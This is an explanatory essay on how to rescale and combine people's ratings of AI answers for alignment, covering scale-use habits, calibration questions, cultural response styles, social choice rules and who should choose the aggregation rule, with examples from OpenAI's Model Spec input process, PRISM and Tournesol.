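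Analysts can at least check whether their result depends on the normalization rule. *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026) calculates how often each participant chose the lowest or highest of five ratings, compares the groups, and repeats its main analysis with z-scores. If a result changes, though, this check can't show which version is right.

The range of ratings a person uses is sometimes related to what a researcher wants to measure. Barrington Leigh (2024) studied people who use only a few values on a life-satisfaction scale. Less educated people do this more often, and correcting for it helps explain why earlier studies that adjusted for income found little or no gain in satisfaction from education.

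### Calibration questions

To separate habit from opinion, researchers need something that everyone should rate alike. *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) uses "calibration questions" for this purpose. Respondents used the same slider from 0 to 100 to rate aspects of their own lives and to rate how dark a circle was, how curvy a line was, and how large a region was on a map of an imaginary continent. Nobody has a stake in how dark a circle is, so a person who rates three circles 45, 50 and 55 when others rate them 20, 50 and 80 probably has a habit of using the middle of the scale.

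Benjamin and colleagues argue that standardizing people's answers to the survey itself can't do this job, because it mixes differences in scale use with real differences in what people think. Their model describes each person's habit with two numbers. Apart from random error, person *i*'s rating of item *q* is

$$r_{iq} = \gamma + \alpha_i + \beta_i (w_{iq} - \gamma)$$

Here $w_{iq}$ is the rating that the average respondent would give in person *i*'s situation, which is the same for everybody on a calibration question. The "shifter" $\alpha_i$ measures how generous the person is, and the "stretcher" $\beta_i$ measures how widely they spread their ratings compared with the average person. The constant γ, the level around which people stretch their ratings, was about 60.

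Of 3,358 American respondents, 95% had stretchers between roughly 0.4 and 1.6. Someone at the top of that range spreads ratings of the same things four times as widely as someone at the bottom, so they would have four times the influence in a raw total. The habit is fairly stable. When many of the respondents answered the same calibration questions again, typically seven weeks later, 88.5% of the variance in stretchers persisted, compared with 55.4% for shifters.

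Suppose P, Q and R had also answered calibration questions, and P turned out to use the slider like the average person. If Q's stretcher is 0.2, Q's 20-point range is equivalent to 100 points from P, and the narrow range is entirely habit. If the stretcher is 1, the narrow range is entirely opinion. If the stretcher is 0.5, Q's range is equivalent to 40 points from P, so correcting for the habit doubles Q's influence and still leaves Q with a milder preference than P's.

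An analyst wouldn't need to know the exact stretcher to choose a winner. If Q and R have the same stretcher and the analyst divides their ratings by it, A wins when the stretcher is above 0.67, B wins when it is between 0.17 and 0.67, and C wins when it is below 0.17. Standardization and min-max rescaling would both overcorrect if the true stretcher were 0.8.

It is difficult to measure one person's stretcher even this precisely. With 18 calibration questions, the standard error averaged 0.27. An estimate of 0.4 would point to B, but it would be only one standard error below 0.67, above which A wins. Dividing by such estimates is also risky because some will be close to zero. Benjamin and colleagues therefore advise against correcting individuals and instead estimate averages and other statistics for the whole group.

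The error in a raw average turns out to be another covariance. If $w_{is}$ is what person *i* would report about their own life on the average person's scale, the raw average differs from the corrected one by

$$\text{mean}(r_{is}) - \text{mean}(w_{is}) = \text{Cov}(\beta_i, w_{is})$$

People with larger stretchers count for more in the raw average. In this survey they tended to have lower well-being, so almost all the corrected averages for four main well-being questions were higher than the raw ones. An analyst who pools AI ratings could likewise estimate the covariance between stretchers and opinions across the whole pool, without relying on any one participant's estimated stretcher.

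The researchers tested their correction by asking people to rate their height on the slider and, elsewhere in the survey, to give it in feet and inches. If the two answers differed only because of scale use and random error, the slope relating them, with both in standard deviations, would be 1. It was 0.49 before the correction and 0.85 after. For weight, the slope rose from 0.40 to 0.91.

### How close should the calibration be to the subject?

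A person's use of rating scales varies by topic. In a follow-up survey with 388 calibration questions on 60 topics, Benjamin and colleagues estimated that about three fifths of the variation in scale use was common to all the topics. A participant's ratings of circles would therefore reveal only part of that person's habit in rating AI answers.

Questions closer to the survey's subject should capture more of a person's rating habit. Well-being researchers often use anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of a person's circumstances that every respondent rates. In Benjamin and colleagues' survey, people who spread their ratings of vignettes widely tended to do the same when rating their own lives, with a correlation of 0.46. The correlation was only 0.12 for ratings of circles and other visual questions.

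However, part of that stronger link may come from opinion. Benjamin and colleagues recount the economist Angus Deaton's objection that people may differ in how well they can imagine the situation in a vignette. They may also fill in missing details from their own lives. *The Comparability of Subjective Scales*, a summary of research on self-reports, also warns against assuming that everyone understands a vignette the same way.

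AI developers would face this problem too. They could ask every participant to rate the same three answers to an arithmetic question: one correct, one with a small slip and one badly wrong. Everyone should put these in the same order, but an accountant might consider the slip much more serious than a poet would. If the accountant gives it 20 and the poet gives it 70, the difference may reflect their opinions about errors, and a correction would wrongly remove it. Using circles avoids this problem but reveals less about how people rate answers, so a study could include both and compare the results.

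These findings also need testing on other people. Benjamin and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and kept only those who passed strict quality checks. One reviewer in The Unjournal's *Evaluation package* praised the method but wanted more diverse and reliable samples. PRISM's participants were much more international, so their habits may differ more.

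### The case for taking ratings at face value

Plant (2024) argues in *A Happy Probability About Happiness (and Other) Scales* that researchers can usually treat people's ratings as comparable. Random differences in how people use a scale cancel out in a large enough sample, just as the average of many poor thermometers can be accurate if their errors are random. Systematic differences don't cancel, so the question is whether they are large enough to change the conclusions.

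Plant gives a reason to expect differences in how people use the scale to be small. People who answer a survey want others to understand them, so they look for the interpretation that everyone else is likely to choose. The obvious one is that the ends of the scale are the realistic extremes and that each step is the same size. After reviewing the evidence, Plant concludes that plausible departures from this pattern would change few findings about happiness. At worst, they might reverse the finding that men are happier than women and move some countries slightly in the international rankings.

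If Plant is right about Q, then Q's ratings reflect Q's actual opinions, and the raw numbers are the ones to add. The stretchers that Benjamin and colleagues estimated seem to contradict this, but they differed mostly between individuals rather than between demographic groups, and large individual differences can coexist with small differences between group averages. Demographic characteristics accounted for only 14% of the variance in stretchers and 7% of the variance in shifters.

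The reliability of AI ratings therefore depends heavily on how many people rate each answer. An average over a thousand participants may be reliable even if their habits vary a great deal. With only five raters, one person with a stretcher of 1.6 can outweigh three with stretchers of 0.4 who disagree. Even in a large pool, the habits cancel out only if they are unrelated to what people prefer.

### Which groups gain or lose influence

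Scale habits can be related to preferences when cultural groups differ in both. *Advancing Research on Racial–Ethnic Health Disparities* reviews US survey studies and reports that African Americans and Latinos tend to choose the ends of five-point scales, while Asian Americans tend to choose the middle, whatever the question is about. These are averages, and many people in each group answer differently.

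Suppose two participants have the same opinion of four answers, but the first favours the ends of the scale and rates them 5, 5, 1 and 1, while the second favours the middle and rates them 4, 3, 3 and 2. The table shows each participant's pull between the best and worst answers. The values are comparable only within a row, because each rule has its own units.

| Rule | Participant who favours the ends | Participant who favours the middle |
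|---|---|---|
| Raw ratings | 4 | 2 |
| Min-max rescaling | 1 | 1 |
| Standardization | 2 | 2.83 |
| Ranks, with tied answers sharing points | 2 | 3 |

The first participant has twice the second's pull in a raw total, equal pull after min-max rescaling, and less under the other two rules. But under those two rules, the first participant has a pull of 2 on four of the six pairs of answers, while the second reaches their maximum pull (2.83 or 3, depending on the rule) on only one pair.

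If the two groups prefer different answers, raw totals favour the group that uses the ends of the scale, and rescaling shifts influence toward the group that uses the middle. As with Q, that shift is a correction only if the difference in how the groups use the scale is a habit.

Benjamin and colleagues used calibration questions to measure how people's use of rating scales varies with religious attendance. Stretchers fell by 0.04 with each step on a six-point scale of attendance, after adjusting for other characteristics, so people who attend services more than once a week had stretchers about 0.2 lower than people who never do. If the two groups' stretchers averaged 0.9 and 1.1, and the groups disagreed about an answer with equal conviction, the frequent attenders would need to make up more than 55% of the participants to win a raw total. With min-max rescaling, they would need only a simple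 majority if habit were the only reason for the difference in ranges.

Correcting whole groups takes less data than correcting individuals. *Identifying differences in the experience of (in)authenticity* corrected ratings from Western, South Asian, East Asian and South-East Asian participants by subtracting each culture's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. But culture explained only 9% of the variation in how often people chose extreme ratings, and the rest lay within the four groups. After this correction, a cautious person in a group that favours the extremes would still have too little influence.

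Analysts also can't safely guess a group's rating habit from its general reputation. *Cultural Bias in Parent Reports* cites a study that found more extreme responses among mothers from more collectivist cultures, who might be expected to be more restrained. The method of correction matters too. In *Correcting for Extreme Response Style*, Schoenmakers, Tijmstra and colleagues (2023) found that two common statistical models for removing the habit rest on substantially different definitions of extreme responding.

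## Who should choose the rescaling rule

Researchers often can't tell how much of a person's narrow range of ratings comes from habit. Even if they could, someone would still have to decide whether strong preferences should count for more than weak ones. The point of collecting ratings is to let other people decide how AI should behave, but Seth Baum (2020) argues in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* that developers can't avoid this decision by leaving it to society.

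### Three decisions that come first

Baum writes that anyone who wants an AI system to follow society's values must first decide whose views count (standing), how to identify them (measurement) and how to combine them (aggregation). Society has no collective view to consult until someone has made all three decisions, and different decisions produce different collective views. A society can vote to change its voting rules, but someone must decide who takes part in that vote and how to count it. In the United States, for example, women first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them.

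The method researchers use to measure people's judgments can greatly change the results. Baum cites a review of 41 studies that estimated how much people discount future gains and losses. The rates ranged from -6%, at which the future matters more than the present, to infinity, at which it doesn't matter. Much of this variation seems to come from differences in method.

Rescaling is part of measurement when it corrects for differences in how people use the scale, and part of aggregation when it sets how much each person's ratings count relative to others'. An analyst who thinks of it as cleaning the data may therefore also be deciding how much influence each person has. The choice of rule can even affect whose ratings count at all, because rules that divide by the spread of a person's ratings leave out anyone who rates everything the same.

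Some people refuse to trade off certain values against anything, which is a problem for any rule that counts intensity. Baum imagines one person who thinks nobody should ever be allowed to pollute excessively and another who thinks nobody should ever restrict how people drive. A system that measured the strength of these views might assign both an infinite value. Developers could insist that no view has infinite strength, but Baum points out that this distorts what such people believe. A slider with fixed ends already distorts their views in this way. Min-max rescaling goes further, since it can give an absolute prohibition and a mild dislike the same pull of 1.

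Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik similarly argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (2025) that collecting people's preferences moves the moral choices in AI design elsewhere, often somewhere hard to inspect. To show how much the result can depend on the formula, they describe a moderation system that must keep or remove the "Napalm Girl" photograph, which shows a naked child and documents the horrors of war. If the system counts the considerations in favour of each option, keeping the photograph scores 2 and removing it scores 1. If it scores each option by a single decisive consideration, the two can tie. If any unfavourable consideration acts as a veto, the system may permit neither.

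Developers can make such a choice without noticing. Halpern and colleagues report that when several people compare the same two answers, many developers keep only the majority's choice before training a reward model. Training on everyone's choices ranks answers by Borda count, at least in the idealized case. Training on only the majority's choices ranks them by how many majority contests they win, which is Copeland's rule. Suppose three people rank three answers X, Y, Z and two rank them Y, Z, X. Y has the highest Borda count, with 7 points to X's 6, but X wins both of its majority contests. An engineer who discards the minority's choices as noise therefore changes the winner from Y to X.

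Seth Baum's later paper, *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (2024), warns that designers could deliberately adopt whichever respectable method gives them the result they want. They would have chosen "an ethically defensible option for an ethically indefensible reason". An analyst who had seen the ratings of P, Q and R could do this for any of the four answers. The analyst could defend A by pointing out that everyone had the same slider, B by appealing to relative utilitarianism, C by appealing to equal variance, and D by appealing to equal ballots. Each argument is respectable, so examining it wouldn't expose the analyst's motive.

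### Analysts, experts, participants or a public body

In most studies the analysts choose the rescaling rule, and they have some claim to that role. They know whether participants rated the same answers, and they have to decide what to do when a divisor is zero. They are clearly the right people to choose when participants are estimating someone else's preference, as Whitfill and Slocum's labelers were, because the choice of divisor is then a question of accuracy.

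Knowing statistics doesn't give analysts the same authority when people are expressing their own preferences. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that we can't work out what ought to be done just by studying what people do or believe, so technologists can't settle such questions alone. Developers also have interests of their own. Baum expects a system designed to maximize a company's shareholder value to have extensive biases. A developer could fairly reply that someone has to choose before the study begins and that the developer will be responsible for the product. This justifies giving developers a part in the decision, but not letting them revise the rule after seeing who wins.

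Experts who argue from axioms offer reasons that anyone can check and that don't depend on which answer wins. But one reputable set of axioms leads to giving each person's ratings the same range, while another argument leads to giving them the same variance. The problem is just as bad for rules that use only rankings. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example in which 23 voters rank three options and three well-known rules each elect a different one. The Borda count elects C. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices, elects A. Ranked pairs, which resolves a cycle by ignoring its narrowest majority, elects B.

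Expert argument is more useful for excluding rules than for picking one. Experts can show that a rule produces cycles, or that it gives very unequal weight to two people with mirror-image ratings, and most people would probably reject such a rule once they understood the problem. But several rules will pass this test, and theorems don't determine which of them a particular group should accept.

The case for letting participants choose the rule is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Conitzer and colleagues also expect more people to accept a system if a broad group is involved in shaping it. But the people who rate a model's answers are usually few and unrepresentative of everyone it will affect. CoVal's participants, for instance, all had to read English. Conitzer and colleagues suggest drawing on methods for selecting citizens' assemblies, groups chosen to resemble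 a whole population. An assembly could hear from statisticians, work through examples like that of P, Q and R, and choose a rule for later studies, though even a well-run one would need some way of counting its own votes. Baum doubts that discussion reliably improves people's judgment, because groups are prone to groupthink and favour their own members.

An independent or public body would take the decision away from those who stand to gain from it. Politicians often draw electoral districts to help their own party, so some US states have given the job to independent commissions. But public control isn't enough by itself. Baum warns that a country with a heavily biased democracy might build a similarly biased AI system. A central body couldn't examine the design of every study, but it could set a default rule, approve departures from it and audit the calculations, while analysts handled the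 details.

This last arrangement seems best when ratings work as votes and a lot depends on them. A small study doesn't need a commission, nor does one where everyone is estimating the same quality. In those cases the analysts can choose the rule, provided they publish enough for others to check what difference it made.

### Using a rule to choose the rule

Suppose P, Q and R vote on the rescaling rule after seeing all the ratings, and care only about which answer wins. A wins under raw totals, so each of them gives that rule the rating they gave A. B wins under min-max rescaling, C under standardization and D under ranking, so they give those rules their ratings of B, C and D respectively. The table of their votes contains the same twelve numbers as the original table, with rules in place of answers.

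Each of the four rules (raw totals, min-max rescaling, standardization, and ranks) therefore selects itself when the three participants use it to combine their ratings. If they try to first choose a rule for choosing rules, they face the same twelve numbers again, and so on without end.

Koray (2000), in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorems*, calls a voting rule self-selective if it selects itself when people use it to choose among rival rules. All four rules pass this test here, but two of them fail if we remove one rival. If we remove raw totals, the participants rate the remaining rules as they rated B, C and D. Min-max rescaling elects C from those three answers, so it selects standardization instead of itself. If we remove only ranks, standardization gives 0.83 to min-max rescaling and 0.76 to itself, so it selects min-max rescaling.

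Koray proved that this kind of failure is hard to avoid for rules that use only rankings. If such a rule treats all options alike, always elects an option that everyone puts first, and selects itself whatever people's preferences are and whichever rivals are available, it must be a dictatorship, in which one person's ranking decides everything. Koray also showed that always selecting itself amounts to satisfying both independence of irrelevant alternatives and strategy-proofness (nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences). Min-max rescaling and standardization reject themselves here because they violate independence.

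The theorem doesn't apply to rules that use ratings, and raw totals always pass the test. The answer they elect has the highest total, so no rival rule can elect an answer with a higher total. But any fixed set of divisors passes for the same reason, whether it counts everybody's points equally, counts Q's five times as much as P's, or counts almost nobody's except P's. Passing is therefore no evidence that the divisors are fair.

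Koray and Slinko noticed that Koray's proof relies on inefficient rivals, rules that sometimes elect one option even though everyone prefers another. In *Self-selective social choice functions* they add a constitution that forbids such rules, and some rules other than dictatorship then become self-selective. *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* (2025) describes other attempts to avoid the result. One attempt succeeds by assuming that the options lie along a line and that people like an option less the farther it is from their favourite. Considering only rivals based on people's first choices doesn't help. A constitution like Koray and Slinko's wouldn't settle the disagreement between P, Q and R, because none of their four rules elects an answer when everyone prefers another.

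Dietrich's *How to reach legitimate decisions when the procedure is controversial* proposes a way to decide without agreeing on a procedure. Each person says which procedure they consider right, each procedure's winner is worked out, and the option with the most people behind it is chosen. Suppose 40% of a large group that uses the ratings of P, Q and R considers raw totals right, 35% favours standardization and 25% favours equalizing the mean absolute difference between answers. No rule has a majority, but the last two both elect C, which wins with 60%. The method helps when different principles lead to the same answer, but not when P, Q and R each defend the rule that elects their own favourite, because A, C and D then have one supporter each. Someone also has to decide to use Dietrich's method, which gives everyone one vote regardless of how strongly they hold their views.

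### Early choices, defaults and supermajorities

Choosing the rule before anyone has seen the answers makes the vote less self-interested, since P can't yet know that raw totals will elect A. Some self-interest remains, because people may know that they tend to use the ends of a scale and would gain from raw totals. Choosing early also doesn't supply a common unit for comparing people's preferences. Someone who doesn't know whether they will turn out to be P or Q must still decide whether P's 30-point preference for A over B matters more than Q's 10-point preference for B over A.

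A group could also start from a default and require a large majority to change it. Suppose again that P, Q and R know the ratings, and that a change needs two of their three votes. Q and R would vote to replace either raw totals or min-max rescaling with ranks, and P and R would vote to replace standardization with ranks. No proposal to abandon ranks could win two votes, because D beats every other answer by two to one. One vote per person isn't a neutral way to choose between these rules, because it ignores how strong people's preferences are, just as ranks do.

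If a change instead needs all three votes, no change can pass and the first rule stays in force. A supermajority requirement therefore gives most of the power to whoever sets the default and the threshold.

"Equal influence" is an attractive default, but people who adopt it have to specify what to equalize, since equalizing ranges, variances or sets of ranks leads to different winning answers. People can discuss that choice without knowing who will gain, for example by considering how often the model repeats itself and how precisely people place the slider. Once they have chosen a default, a supermajority requirement is most useful against proposals to give some participants more influence than the default allows.

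### What the safeguards can and can't do

If analysts fix the rule before collecting data, they can't choose it based on which answer wins. Their plan also has to specify which ratings set the divisors and how to handle near-duplicates, ties and people who rate everything alike. Under standardization, for example, including the garbled answer in the calculation changed the winner from C to B. Analysts can test the plan on pilot ratings that they won't use in the final result. If an unforeseen problem forces a change, they can also publish the result under the original plan. Someone other than the designers should review the plan, because the designers could still choose a rule that they expect to favour a particular group.

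Telling participants how their ratings will count is fair to them, but it may also help them manipulate the result. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of a person who would honestly rate an answer 3 out of 10 when two others rate it 6. By rating it 0 instead, they lower the average from 5 to 4, closer to the 3 they think it deserves. The median is 6 either way. People have less incentive to manipulate if they don't know the rule, but Conitzer and colleagues compare relying on their ignorance to relying on secrecy for computer security.

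Telling raters how their ratings will be counted does more harm under raw totals, where exaggerating gives a rater more influence, than under standardization, where raters who have no idea which answers will be close do best by rating sincerely. If a voting rule works only while voters don't understand it, that is a good reason to choose another.

If developers publish the individual ratings with identifying details removed, other people can apply a different rule. They can also check whether someone has used a supposed correction to remove inconvenient feedback, a danger that Conitzer and colleagues raise.

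Publishing each person's effective weight is also useful, but the term needs a definition. One possibility is how much a single point on the slider counts. Another is the size of a participant's pull, added up over all six pairs of answers. The table shows both as percentages of the total for P, Q and R, rounded to whole numbers.

| Rule | Weight of one point (P, Q, R) | Share of all pull (P, Q, R) |
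|---|---|---|
| Raw totals | 33, 33, 33 | 75, 12, 13 |
| Min-max rescaling | 9, 45, 45 | 37, 31, 32 |
| Standardization | 8, 46, 46 | 33, 33, 34 |
| Ranks | Not defined | 33, 33, 33 |

A developer who used raw totals could truthfully report that every participant had the same weight per point, even though P accounted for three quarters of the pull. A developer who used min-max rescaling would appear to favour Q and R when judged by weight per point, but to favour P slightly when judged by share of the pull. Publishing both figures would prevent developers from misleading readers by choosing only one.

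Reporting results under several rules shows readers whether the choice of rule mattered. Analysts should list those rules in advance too, or they could leave out the one that gives an unwelcome result. They also need a plan for conflicting results, since training on a single reward eventually requires a single set of scores. If the results conflict, the developer could treat the question as unresolved and not train the model toward any one answer.

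The developer could also let users decide. Baum and Slavkovik draw on the economist Amartya Sen's idea that some matters should be up to individuals. They give the example of someone who considers nudity wrong and wants their own phone to block such images. They argue that pooling many users' views to settle this would violate that person's autonomy. If each user can choose, the developer doesn't need to compare the strength of different people's preferences. This won't work for behaviour that affects other people.

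### From a call for social choice to current practice

Conitzer and colleagues (2024) called on AI researchers to use social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, to decide who gives feedback, what form it takes, and how to combine it. In one of their proposals, a jury ranks the answers to each prompt, and a formula combines the rankings before anyone trains a reward model. In another, a model predicts how each member of a representative sample would rate an answer, and a formula combines the predicted ratings. Both require the developer to write the formula down. The second also requires a rescaling rule, because predicted ratings are no easier to compare between people than real ones.

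Much of the research since then has examined what the formulas do. Halpern and colleagues' 2026 survey describes how some researchers identify the voting rules implicit in standard training, prove where those rules fail and propose replacements. Other researchers train several reward models to represent different groups or patterns of preference, instead of one for everyone. Most of the methods in the survey use only people's choices between pairs of answers, so they offer limited guidance on rescaling ratings. The survey also covers what different rules do in much more depth than who should choose between them.

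OpenAI made such decisions in 2025, when it sought public input to improve the Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave. Participants ranked answers to contested prompts, and a reasoning model ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec. OpenAI reports that the two agreed about 80% of the time. Where they disagreed, a researcher or an AI model drafted possible changes to the document, focusing on preferences that participants shared.

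OpenAI's staff then decided which disagreements would lead to changes. They adopted some proposals, deferred others, and rejected others for reasons of principle or feasibility. They weighed what participants wanted against safety policy, product changes already under way, and risks that people judging single prompts might not have considered, such as large-scale political persuasion. The company did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected their views, and it acknowledges that a process with many automated parts may lack legitimacy.

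OpenAI made the decisions, using evidence from the participants. A fairer rescaling rule could have changed that evidence but would not have given participants control over the outcome. The focus on shared preferences also made the choice of rule less important, since rules give different results mainly where people disagree. OpenAI did publish the individual ratings, so outsiders can try other rules.

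Under the normal revision process described in OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change to the document, and a broad group from across its departments approves the final version. OpenAI writes that published rules constrain change because any change must be explicit, and that people often agree once they have to write down the trade-offs precisely. The same reasoning supports publishing the rule for combining ratings, including everyone's divisors.

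Other projects have used different safeguards. PRISM's researchers themselves chose how to analyse the ratings, but they reported model rankings both with and without standardization. Tournesol, the video-comparison platform, publishes its default procedure so that volunteers can read the rule before they take part. However, they can't work out how much their own comparisons will count.
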